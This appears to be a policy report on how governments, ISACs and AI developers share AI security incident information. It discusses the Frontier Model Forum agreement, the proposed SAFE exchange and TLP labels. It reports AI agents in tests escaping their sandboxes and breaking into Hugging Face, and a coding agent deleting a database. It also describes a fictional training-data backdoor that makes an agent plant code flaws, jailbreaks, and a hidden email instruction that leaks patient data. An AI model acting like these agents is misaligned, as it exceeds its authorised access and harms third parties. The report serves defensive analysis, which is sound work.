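| A foreign weapons program seeks help from a model | An intelligence agency and the developer, each with part of the picture | Each other | Hersman's fusion center |
| A coding agent deletes a database by mistake | The agent's owner and its vendor | Companies with similar agents | None of them |

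IT-ISAC's case is convincing for the phishing emails. It points out that nobody has created a separate ISAC for phishing or custom malware, and that a center's analysts are supposed to weigh all the threats to their members together. A bank deciding what to fix first would gain little from a second set of alerts covering only attacks that involve AI. IT-ISAC also says the government can already share what it knows about such attacks with the ISACs through trusted channels. If agencies have useful warnings and aren't sending them, a new center may not change that.

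But IT-ISAC describes the proposal as a center for threats driven by AI, while the plan was also meant to cover attacks on AI systems. The insurer's case is harder for existing centers to handle because its warning is also useful to other sectors and to the model's developer. In the earlier example of one hidden instruction that worked at eight organizations, an AI-ISAC could have received all eight reports and suspected the model. This is probably the best argument for a new center, but it holds only if members or their ISACs send it the reports.

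The existing ISACs might achieve the same thing at less cost by agreeing to send every report of an attack on an AI system, with the victim's name removed, to one shared team of analysts. The team would need a contact at each major developer, but not its own members or alert system.

### Developers and intelligence agencies

Banerjee and Aarne are concerned with attacks that a model's users may be unable to detect. They focus on integrity, meaning that nobody has secretly altered a model or the data and equipment used to build it. One danger is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that only a particular trigger activates. They cite research at Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. Developers train models on enormous collections of text, so an inspector who checks a sample could easily miss them.

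The paper opens with a fictional attack in 2028. Chinese intelligence operatives steal the login details of engineers at an AI company and study how it filters its training data. They then fill public code repositories with material that will pass the filters. The company's next coding agent learns from this material and adds subtle flaws to the code it writes when it recognizes American software. Banks and government agencies use the agent for nine months before the company finds out.

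In that story, the developer has the best technical evidence, including its login records and training data. An intelligence agency might have the rest, such as a report that operatives were studying the company's filters. Neither would normally send this information to an ISAC for hospitals or banks. If they had shared it directly with each other, the attack might have ended months earlier, so Banerjee and Aarne have identified a gap that a center for infrastructure operators would not fill by itself.

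In another section, however, the plan tells DHS, CAISI, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to help leading AI developers protect their technology from hackers and insiders. Banerjee and Aarne's proposal would create a permanent organization for that cooperation. Whether one is needed depends partly on how likely such attacks are, and the real case they describe is much smaller than their scenario. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek's R1 model learned from it in a way that let users get around its safeguards.

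An exchange limited to developers and agencies would also leave out the organizations with the most repairs to make. Once the company in the story discovered the backdoor, every bank that had used the agent would need to know which versions were affected and how to find the flawed code. The AI-ISAC would have to send users that information directly or through the sector ISACs.

### The case for a classified center

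Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, is more concerned about people who misuse models than about people who attack them. She begins with a dispute over two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the government forced the company to take offline on June 12, 2026. Anthropic objected that the government had acted over a narrow jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards that worked only in limited circumstances. The company restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman describes the episode as a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up the rules as they went because they lacked a shared set of facts.

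She expects the next crisis to involve biology, where sharing is harder than in cybersecurity. Cyberattacks are common, and companies have decades of practice exchanging unclassified information about them. There are very few real cases of biological misuse to learn from, and no established channel between government and industry. Much of what the government knows about who is seeking biological weapons is highly classified.

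Suppose an intelligence agency learns from an informant that a foreign laboratory is using an American model to plan work on a dangerous virus. The agency can't tell the developer without risking the informant's life. The developer has noticed several accounts asking unusual questions about viruses, but they look much like the accounts of legitimate researchers. In a fusion center, a few people with security clearances could compare the informant's report with those accounts, and the developer could investigate the right ones without anyone outside the center learning the informant's name.

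Hersman's center therefore fits this problem well, but it would do little for the insurer. The hidden line in the email isn't secret, and the companies that need to know about it have few employees with security clearances. If a classified center became the main repository for AI threat information, agencies would have to declassify each warning before a hospital could use it, and by then the warning could be out of date.

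A developer might also hesitate to tell a government center about a new jailbreak if the government could respond by taking its model offline. Rules on how agencies may use what they learn would help, but Hersman says that trust between developers and the government is running low. She notes that several research institutes have made similar proposals, including one for a "federal fusion point for AI risk information." This suggests that people who study the problem see the same gap, but it doesn't show that developers would take part.

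Each proposal suits different information, so they compete less than they appear to. A single center could try to handle all of it, with classified discussions for some members and ordinary alerts for the rest, but it would take longer to build. Separate centers would leave victims unsure where to report. None of the proposals clearly covers a coding agent that deletes a database without any attacker involved, although many companies now give agents enough access to do this.

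### What the experts' ranking can show

A wider group of experts has supported better sharing in general. Gekker and colleagues consulted people from industry, government and civil society for their July 2026 agenda, first in interviews and then in a workshop. These experts rated areas of work for importance and for cost-effectiveness, meaning the security gained for the effort and money spent.

The participants ranked information and incident sharing second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI, but sixth in cost-effectiveness. A public hub of security resources ranked first in cost-effectiveness, and playbooks for responding to incidents ranked third. The lower ranking for sharing seems plausible, since an organization can write a playbook by itself, while an exchange is useful only when many organizations contribute.

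The researchers selected only a little over 20 participants, so replacing a few of them could have changed the ranking. Staff of Irregular, a company that sells AI security services, helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND, the research institute that employs several of the other authors, asked independent reviewers to check whether the design favored Irregular. The company's disclosed interests are mainly in testing and auditing, so it had less reason to raise the ranking of information sharing than that of some other areas.

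The result doesn't settle the dispute over the AI-ISAC. The item participants ranked, "dedicated, trusted systems" for sharing among AI companies, other industries and government, would cover the AI-ISAC, Hersman's center and perhaps a new service run by the existing ISACs. The same paper also recommends that the government share classified threat intelligence with AI developers, which supports some version of the proposals by Hersman and by Banerjee and Aarne.

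### CISA's AI collaboration playbook

The hospital can tell the government about its attack without waiting for a new center. In January 2025, six months before the action plan, CISA published an *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, mainly for partners in its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a group in which the agency works with companies and other governments. The playbook drew on two exercises in 2024 in which participants talked through imaginary AI incidents.

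The playbook includes a checklist of what partners can report. It broadly covers what happened, when and how someone detected it, which AI systems it affected, and what technical evidence and remedies are available. The hospital could supply most of this from the record its analyst has already written. Sharing any of this is voluntary, and the sender can attach a label that limits how widely others may share the information.

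CISA can then check the report, add what it knows from other sources, and look for other organizations at risk. It may notify them, work with its partners on a defense, or publish an advisory. It doesn't promise to do any of this, so the hospital could send a careful report and never learn whether it protected anyone. The playbook also focuses on cybersecurity, so a company whose AI agent deleted company data with no intruder involved might reasonably conclude that the checklist was not meant for it.

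This already does part of the AI-ISAC's job, since CISA works with every critical infrastructure sector, but it lacks members who regularly receive reports about AI and expect to contribute their own. How well it works depends largely on how many staff CISA can spare, and in February 2026 the agency was still trying to replace staff it had lost.

### Gold Eagle and flaws found by AI

Advanced AI models have become good at finding flaws in software, and attackers can use them as easily as defenders can. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed agencies to work with companies on AI security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. One of the order's instructions was to create an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with voluntary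 help from AI companies and infrastructure operators.

The government announced the result, Gold Eagle, in July. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) manage it, according to Wiley. Developers of open-source models are also taking part, The Straits Times reported in *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*, but the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, did not name any developers.

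Suppose that a security company asks an AI model to examine a popular program for booking hospital appointments, and the model finds a way to read patients' records without a password. In the same week, three other companies find the same flaw with their own models. The reports would go through these steps:

1. The companies send their findings to Gold Eagle, whose software helps to check that the flaw is real and to recognize that all four reports describe it.
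2. If the finding meets the usual requirements for coordinated disclosure, it becomes a case in VINCE, an online platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.
3. The people handling the case work with the program's maker on a repair, and decide how urgent it is compared with everything else that needs fixing.
4. The maker releases a patch, and Gold Eagle helps to get it to hospitals and other operators.

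ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes the clearinghouse as a supplement to VINCE, needed because AI was finding more flaws than CISA could handle with that platform alone. Gold Eagle is also supposed to coordinate the search for flaws. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch that the government wants teams with powerful models to examine as much software as possible without duplicating work on the same programs.

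Gold Eagle is not an exchange for AI incidents, despite the words "AI cybersecurity" in the order. In the appointment-software example, AI found a flaw in an ordinary program, whereas in the attack on the hospital's assistant, the attacker tricked the AI itself. Wiley's analysis advises companies to keep reporting active incidents through the existing channels. Even if somebody submitted the hidden line in the email as a vulnerability, Gold Eagle would have trouble handling it, because its work leads toward a patch, which prompt injection still lacks.

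There is some overlap because AI products contain ordinary code. The flaw behind the one-click attack on OpenClaw, for example, was a conventional web vulnerability. If an AI tool had found it first, Gold Eagle would have been a suitable place to report it. But an incident exchange collects details that Gold Eagle could not have given OpenClaw's users: whether criminals were already using the flaw, what they did once they got in, and which of the agent's permissions made the damage worse.

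Gold Eagle shows that the government can open a channel with AI companies quickly. It launched less than two months after the order, partly because VINCE already existed, and the White House said it was already receiving and ranking vulnerabilities at launch. The AI-ISAC has no comparable platform to build on. Its task is also more delicate, because an incident report usually describes somebody's loss, whereas a flaw can be reported to the software's maker without embarrassing any user. According to The Record, even Gold Eagle depends on the legal protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015).

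### The task force meeting in November 2026

When the task force met on November 12, Emil Michael, its vice chair and the Defense Department's technology chief, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to CNA. The members also discussed how infrastructure operators could report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences.

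Standards for developers would cover events that the AI-ISAC proposal does not mention. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer, OpenAI and other companies disclosed other cases in which agents had escaped their test environments. CNA reports that the companies often disclosed these cases weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found out. Usually only the developer can see what its agent was doing and why. The victims, whose security teams may still be hunting for a human intruder, need to know, and so do other developers running similar tests.

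CNA's account doesn't specify what would count as a safety incident, how soon a developer would have to report it, whether the standards would be compulsory, or who would receive the reports. If reports went only to the government, officials could spot a pattern across companies, but a hospital using an agent involved in an incident would learn of it only if someone passed on a warning.

Encouraging infrastructure operators to report is mainly a legal problem. DHS has set up a new council where they can discuss threats with the government, but according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the council lacks the liability protections of its predecessor. The task force was still discussing its options in November, and CISA 2015 was due to expire in December.

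## Exchanges among AI developers and vendors

AI companies are making their own arrangements while the government settles its plans. Six of the largest developers have had an agreement to share information in confidence since 2025. In August 2026 a much larger alliance of technology companies published a draft scheme for reporting AI security incidents, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Such an exchange might help in cases like a break-in that July, when the victim and the company responsible each held part of the evidence for about a week without knowing that the other had the rest.

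### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity challenges broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) dates the attack from July 9 to July 13, while other accounts say it began on July 11.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion early the following week and announced it on Thursday, July 16. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company determined from a log of more than 17,000 events that an AI agent had run the entire attack, but it didn't know which model powered the agent or who had launched it. It told law enforcement and brought in outside investigators.

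*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), dates OpenAI's side of the same incident. On July 16, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack, apparently to find out whether it was among the victims. Three days later, it found that its own agents had attacked part of its infrastructure and connected this with the cybersecurity tests. Its investigators also found some Hugging Face credentials, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face to help cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had. OpenAI realized only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

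Hugging Face could see what the intruder had done on its systems, but it also needed to know who controlled the agents, whether they had stopped for good, and what had become of anything they took. It had little chance of working this out from the agents' behavior. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company used only internally, so nobody outside OpenAI would have known how it behaved.

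OpenAI had records that could answer many of these questions, but it had no reason to connect them with a break-in at another company. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the research institute METR later used the records to count about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents attacked Hugging Face directly.

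An exchange could hardly have prevented the attack, because Hugging Face noticed it only around the time it ended. But it might have helped OpenAI recognize the incident sooner in the week that followed. For example, Hugging Face could have sent every large developer hashes of the credentials it had canceled. Each developer could then have hashed the credentials in its own agents' logs and looked for a match, without learning any credentials it didn't already have. OpenAI eventually recognized the incident through such a match, so a search a few days earlier might well have worked.

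Public disclosure partly served this purpose, since OpenAI got in touch the same day. But OpenAI seems to have done so as a possible victim, and at that point neither company had a reason to compare credentials. In a useful exchange, developers would routinely check whether an unexplained AI agent is one of their own.

The delay also affected organizations that did not know they were involved. OpenAI's report describes other third parties whose publicly exposed credentials the agents had used in the attack. Anyone could have found those credentials, so the owners needed a quick warning. OpenAI could identify the owners only after it had recognized what its agents had done.

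Hugging Face also needed help that only developers could give. It first tried to analyze the log with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The developers of the commercial models might have been able to lift the block for a verified victim if an exchange had put Hugging Face in touch with the right people there.

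Outsiders know less about this week than about the attack itself. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only the period from July 7 to July 13, so their 91-page analysis stops before the events most relevant to this section. The dates of OpenAI's investigation come from OpenAI.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

OpenAI already belonged to an exchange, the Frontier Model Forum, when this happened. It founded the nonprofit with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025, all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from the most advanced AI. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that experts and lawyers from the member companies had spent the previous year helping to define what the agreement would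 cover.

The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as a new jailbreak or a way of poisoning its training data.
- Threats to the models, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to them or manipulate them. Members can share indicators and information about likely attackers.
- Capabilities of concern, meaning things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale. Examples include helping with biological weapons, hacking, and acting autonomously.

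Members can use the information they receive only for the purposes listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). For instance, if Anthropic reported a jailbreak to Google, Google could test its own models against it, train them to resist it, and improve its systems for monitoring misuse, but it could not use the report to win over Anthropic's customers.

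The Forum says it has built legal and technical systems that keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Its public documents don't explain how these systems work, including how many people at each company may read a report and whether the report names its sender. With only six members, removing the name might do little to hide the sender, since engineers at a rival could often guess whose model had the flaw.

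There is some evidence that members use the agreement. Around the time they signed it, the Frontier Model Forum was already helping to alert researchers at other members when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on attackers. The Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, adds that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to prepare guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, such as a question about how a virus spreads, which could be innocent or dangerous depending on who asks.

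The only example from a source outside the Forum is in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026), which reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which somebody trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one in breach of its owner's terms. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. If the report is right, rivals will share information at least when they face a common competitor, but this is weaker evidence that they would tell one another about their own embarrassing failures.

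The Forum concluded in May 2026 that its first year had led to concrete improvements in safety and security at its members. It didn't describe those improvements or say how many reports there were. MITRE also gave no count of reports for its exchange.

The agreement would have done little for Hugging Face, which is not a member. The agreement's definition of a threat covers attacks on models but not attacks by them, although OpenAI could have told the other five developers about its agents under "capabilities of concern." The Forum's published documents do not require members to share particular incidents or to share them by a certain date. The Forum also plans to add other advanced AI developers before anyone else, so companies harmed by a model's behavior would still depend on its developer to tell them directly.

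The Forum defends this narrow scope by arguing that a small group with a well-defined subject can bring together the engineers working on a problem, while open-ended exchanges send their members too many reports of little value. This argument is reasonable for jailbreaks, which the developer is usually best placed to fix. It is less convincing when an agent breaks into another company, because the victim also has repairs to make.

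In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director told a House subcommittee in June that policymakers should strengthen existing channels, including the Forum's and the ISACs', rather than create new ones. He expected this to be faster because the participants already trusted one another. A month later, a member of the Forum and a company outside it worked on the same incident for four days before they realized they were both working on it.

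### What the SAFE draft would require

Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance days after the July incident became public. The nonprofit Linux Foundation now runs it. On August 4, the foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on the draft SAFE guidelines. Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face, the victim of the July incident, had helped write the draft. The alliance had more than 120 members by then, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

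SAFE would be open to companies that develop or use AI, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would agree to report an incident in which an AI system does any of the following:

- accesses or exploits somebody else's system without authorization
- breaches confidential information
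- continues to probe a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorized

The break-in at Hugging Face would clearly qualify. The attack on the insurer's assistant probably would too, because the assistant sent customers' claims to an outsider. The coding agent that reportedly deleted a live database on Replit is harder to classify, because it was working on a system it had access to and destroyed information rather than exposing it. SAFE would therefore cover some failures that involve no attacker, mainly those in which an agent harms someone else's security.

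According to the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." An agent in a security test may attack a real company because it has concluded that everything it can reach is part of the simulation. Its developer could offer this as an explanation but would still have to report the attack. Without this rule, a developer could avoid reporting almost any escape by describing it as a misunderstanding.

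Members would also have to report certain near misses. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects these to be the most valuable reports. He argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news, even though other companies with similar agents need to know about it. The July attack supports his point. Hugging Face's account in Fortune suggests that the attack almost failed, since most of the 17,600 actions the company counted failed and led nowhere. If the rest had also failed, the only good record might have been in OpenAI's logs.

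Deciding which near misses count is difficult. Agents in security tests constantly try things that don't work, and an exchange would learn very little from receiving every failed login. The Frontier Model Forum warned about this in May, before SAFE existed. It recommended that formal reporting rules cover only serious incidents and that companies discuss near misses through voluntary channels. SAFE would mix the two approaches, because joining would be voluntary but members would then have to report.

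After an incident, members would preserve the prompts, the agent's actions and tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. This is most of what the hospital in the earlier example needed to record. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, said the software that connects a model to its tools is like a flight recorder because it can monitor everything the agent does. SAFE's analysts would look for failures that recur across incidents and recommend defenses. They might also publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings that other companies could load into their systems.

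The Linux Foundation proposes independent governance for SAFE that represents different parts of the industry, so that no single vendor controls the findings. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers," which presumably means they could attend and comment but not decide what SAFE investigates or publishes. Like the banks in FS-ISAC, AI developers would probably want assurance that regulators couldn't read their confidential reports.

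### SAFE's deadlines and the July incident

Under the draft, members would notify affected organizations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. They would publish preliminary findings within 30 days, when appropriate, and an update on repairs would follow within 90. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.

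If SAFE had been running in July, with both companies as members and each deadline counted from the day a company recognized an incident, the results would have looked roughly like this.

| Date | What happened | What SAFE would have required |
|---|---|---|
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Nothing until somebody noticed |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Possibly a confidential report from Hugging Face, due between July 17 and July 22 depending on when it detected the attack |
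| July 19 | OpenAI found that its agents had attacked its own infrastructure | Possibly a near-miss report from OpenAI by July 23 |
| July 20 | OpenAI recognized its agents as the attackers | Prompt notice to Hugging Face, which was already on the line |
| July 23 | | Notice from OpenAI to any customers whose data it believed the incident had exposed |
| July 24 | | OpenAI's confidential report |
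| August 19 | | OpenAI's preliminary public findings |
| August 26 | OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood published their analysis | |
| October 18 | | OpenAI's update on repairs |

These deadlines would have changed little of what OpenAI did after July 20. It announced its role the next day, according to a reader's comment on CircleID, a site about internet policy, and presented some findings at a security conference on August 5. Its full report came a week after the 30-day deadline, but the earlier disclosures might have been enough for a preliminary report.

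Most of the lost time came before July 20, and a reporting deadline can't start until somebody recognizes the incident. SAFE could have helped at that stage only if Hugging Face had reported early and SAFE's staff had passed the indicators to developers immediately. Four business days is slow for that purpose. Hugging Face disclosed the incident publicly at least as quickly as the draft would have required it to report to SAFE.

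The confidential report might have been more useful to other developers. Until METR and Redwood's analysis came out, outsiders thought one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face, when about 700 had. A report on July 24 could have given SAFE's analysts a month to study how so many agents came to cooperate, although OpenAI might not have known this itself after four days. The deadlines would probably matter more for developers that disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, as several did in 2026.

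### Objections and the alliance's replies

SAFE is still a proposal. In early September, the front page of the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still presented the draft as a current request for comments. The alliance has kept growing since then, but when the software company GitLab joined on October 19, its *Building AI security in the open* (2026) discussed GitLab's own tools and didn't mention SAFE. As of mid-November, the alliance does not appear to have announced the outcome of the consultation, a revised draft or a start date.

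A more serious problem is that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have not joined. Tech.eu reported from a conference in Prague that the alliance's website listed none of them in October. OpenAI and Anthropic developed the agents in the best-known incidents, so without them SAFE would miss many of the events it was meant to cover. A victim that belonged to SAFE could still report such a break-in, but it couldn't supply the agent's prompts or explain what the developer had asked the agent to do.

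Asked about OpenAI's absence at the conference, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, replied that several big companies had not signed up and that the Linux Foundation was still vetting hundreds of applicants. The vetting could explain a delay, but he didn't say that OpenAI had applied. The absent companies may have other plans. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, those three companies want to launch their own safety standards body by early 2027, though it would not necessarily exchange incident reports.

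Weatherford was also asked whether members would share with their rivals. He acknowledged that some companies would question whether sharing was in their interest, and pointed to the large number that had joined. But joining the alliance is easier than reporting to SAFE. A company can join to promote open-source tools, which take up most of Nvidia's announcement, and nobody has yet had to send SAFE a report that could embarrass them.

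The deadline for publication could make such reports less candid. Suppose a company's agent gets into a supplier's network, and the engineers suspect, but aren't sure, that a manager had switched off a safeguard to save time. If they put this in the confidential report, the company may have to address it in public a few weeks later, perhaps while the supplier is deciding whether to sue. Axios points out that SAFE has no formal safe harbor for companies that disclose damaging details, so the company's lawyers might tell the engineers to leave the suspicion out.

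The Frontier Model Forum raised a related concern about reporting deadlines in general in its May paper. If companies must report final findings before they can finish investigating, they will either submit unreliable findings or struggle to comply. Thirty days would have been tight in July, when the independent analysis of a single week of activity took until late August.

The draft makes publication "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints," so a company that expected a lawsuit could probably delay it. An exception that broad might excuse almost anyone. Julien Soriano, Nvidia's deputy security chief, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But he spoke around the time the draft came out, when few outsiders had had a chance to study it, and the developers with the most to lose were not members.

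Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official and licensed pilot, worries instead that SAFE will publish too little. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he recalls filing a report with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the Linux Foundation cites as an example for SAFE. He had briefly flown into restricted airspace after another radio call blocked part of his instructions. He was willing to report the mistake because NASA doesn't regulate pilots or employ them commercially, his identity was protected, and prompt filing gave him limited immunity.

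Accascina says the SAFE draft has no equivalent of NASA, since it relies on the participating companies and gives no role to an international public institution. He proposes keeping individual reports confidential and making the lessons public by default. A company could correct mistakes and point out dangers, but it could not decide alone whether to publish. This would make it easier for the supplier to be candid, because SAFE could warn others about disabled safeguards without revealing whose manager was responsible. Confidentiality would work less well for an incident as famous as July's, which readers would recognize even with the names removed.

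Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on the article, doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the immunity that pilots get. He also noted that air traffic controllers can see a plane stray off course without waiting for the pilot's report, and asked what comparable power SAFE would have. Accascina agreed this was a good point and said SAFE would at least provide a common record. When an agent breaks into another company, the victim can detect the intrusion itself, as Hugging Face did. Near misses usually have no outside witness, so SAFE would depend almost entirely on its members' honesty for the reports that Krell considers most valuable.

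### How the two arrangements compare

| | Frontier Model Forum agreement | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Open to AI developers and users, vendors, researchers and infrastructure operators; governments may observe |
| Scope | Flaws in advanced models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities | Unauthorized access, breaches of confidential information, continued probing, and certain near misses |
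| Confidentiality | Members only, for listed safety and security purposes | Confidential report first, then public findings when appropriate |
| Duty to report | None in the published terms | Within four business days |

Unlike the Forum, SAFE has the victims and a duty to report, but it lacks the Forum's developers. Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the Forum and the alliance, so their staff might be the first to notice the same failure in each. They may not be free to pass the warning on, however, because the Forum's permitted uses include research, testing and repairs to a member's own systems, but not forwarding a report to another exchange.

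## Confidentiality rules and legal protection for those who share

Members of the Frontier Model Forum promise to limit what they do with a report. Every exchange depends on promises like this, whether made through a label, a meeting rule or a signed contract. But they protect the sender only from the recipients. A hospital that reports an attack also has to consider patients who might sue, regulators, and journalists who can request government records. In the US, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) addresses many of these risks. Congress wrote it long before companies had AI agents, and in early December 2026 it was days from expiring.

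### Labels, meetings and contracts

The usual labels come from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. FIRST published the current version, 2.0, in August 2022 as *TRAFFIC LIGHT PROTOCOL (TLP)* (2022). It has four labels, one of which has a stricter variant. The last column shows how the hospital from the earlier example might use them.

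| Label | Who may have the information | The hospital's use |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people in that exchange, meeting or conversation | A weakness it has not yet fixed, described on a call |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organization who need it | The assistant's system prompt and permissions |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organization's clients who need it | The hidden line and a rule for detecting it |
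| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | The address that received the patient list |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Advice to delete hidden text from emails |

Enel CERT's *Traffic Light Protocol*, the rules of an Italian energy company's response team, reserves RED for information that nobody can act on without significant risk to the organizations involved. According to a copy of the standard from the security company sematicon, AMBER+STRICT is for information that the recipient needs colleagues' help to act on but that would be risky to share more widely. Older reports may use the label TLP:WHITE, which lmodel, a site that documents data formats, treats as interchangeable with CLEAR.

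TLP is a convention rather than a law, so a recipient that ignores a label may lose the sender's trust or its place in the exchange, but it doesn't commit an offense merely by doing so. Labels also don't override public-records laws, so a city can't refuse a journalist's request just because a document is marked AMBER.

Under the Chatham House Rule, people at a meeting may use what they hear, but they may not reveal who said it or who else was there. The rule protects the source of information, whereas TLP limits where the information can go. An analyst who heard about the attack under the Chatham House Rule could describe the method to anyone as long as she didn't identify the hospital, but under TLP:RED she couldn't describe it to anyone outside the meeting.

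A data-sharing agreement is a contract, so a court can enforce it. The agreement can specify who may read a report, for what purpose, how long they may keep it, and what they must do if a court demands a copy. MITRE's incident exchange accepts reports under such an agreement. A membership contract can also require members to follow TLP, so that ignoring a TLP label breaches the contract. But the hospital would still have to prove which recipient leaked its report and what the leak cost, and both are difficult when 200 organizations received the same file.

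### When a recipient can't tell its vendor

Suppose a clinic receives the hospital's report labeled TLP:AMBER+STRICT. Its engineers find the same weakness in their own assistant, and it comes from the vendor's software for converting emails to plain text. Only the vendor can repair that software, but under the label, the clinic may not tell the vendor about the report.

Plain AMBER might not help. It lets recipients pass information to clients, and the online notes *Traffic Light Protocol* define clients as those who receive cybersecurity services from an organization. Here the clinic is the vendor's customer, so the warning would have to go from client to provider. CERT.br (2022), Brazil's national response team, wrote that FIRST's working group still had to address what recipients may share with service providers, among other questions. FS-ISAC's default label already lets members warn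 a vendor in confidence.

The clinic can ask for permission to share more widely, which even the first version of FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, since superseded, required. But if the exchange has removed the hospital's name, the exchange's staff have to relay the request and the reply while the vendor's other customers remain exposed. The clinic could instead ask the vendor a general question, such as whether its converter deletes invisible text. That may be enough to get the flaw fixed, although a perceptive vendor could guess why the clinic was asking.

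The sender can prevent most of this trouble by adding a sentence that allows recipients to inform the maker of any affected product. It can also label the parts of a STIX record separately, so that the vendor may see the hidden line but not the hospital's system prompt.

AI tools also make it easier to violate a TLP label by accident. If someone at the clinic pastes the report into another company's chatbot to get a summary, the text has left the organization. People could disagree about whether this counts as sharing under TLP, since many organizations already keep their email on another company's servers. An exchange would benefit from settling this in its rules.

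### What CISA 2015 authorizes

CISA 2015 lets companies protect computer systems by monitoring their own networks, running defensive measures on them, and exchanging "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with one another and with governments. They may do so "notwithstanding any other provision of law," according to the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. Sharing is voluntary, and the government can't make its own warnings conditional on a company's contributions.

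Almost all of these rules and protections depend on two definitions in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024). One defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through a computer system that could lead to an "unauthorized effort to adversely impact" the confidentiality, integrity, availability or security of a system or its data. The definition excludes actions that the First Amendment protects and those that only violate a consumer product's terms of service or license.

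A cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of the following:

- suspicious probing of a system
- a way to defeat a security control or exploit a vulnerability
- a vulnerability itself
- a way to trick a legitimate user into helping an attacker
- an attacker's remote control of a system
- the actual or potential harm from an incident
- any other attribute of a threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it

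This definition is much broader than what security analysts mean by an indicator, because it includes techniques and vulnerabilities as well as file hashes and internet addresses.

Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that is not directly related to a threat, if it knows at the time that the information identifies a specific person. It can review the material by hand or use software designed for the purpose. The hospital would have to delete the 212 patients' names, but it could keep the attacker's email address. Sharing a name that nobody noticed in a long chat log might not violate the rule, because the duty depends on what the sender knows. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that recent inspector general reviews have found no personal information shared in violation of the act.

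The act can also give a TLP label some legal weight, because companies that receive an indicator must comply with any lawful restriction the sender has placed on it. The act protects only sharing that follows its rules, so a bank that forwarded an AMBER+STRICT indicator to its vendor might lose that protection. This reading is plausible but not settled, and it wouldn't apply to parts of a report that don't qualify as indicators.

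### The five main protections

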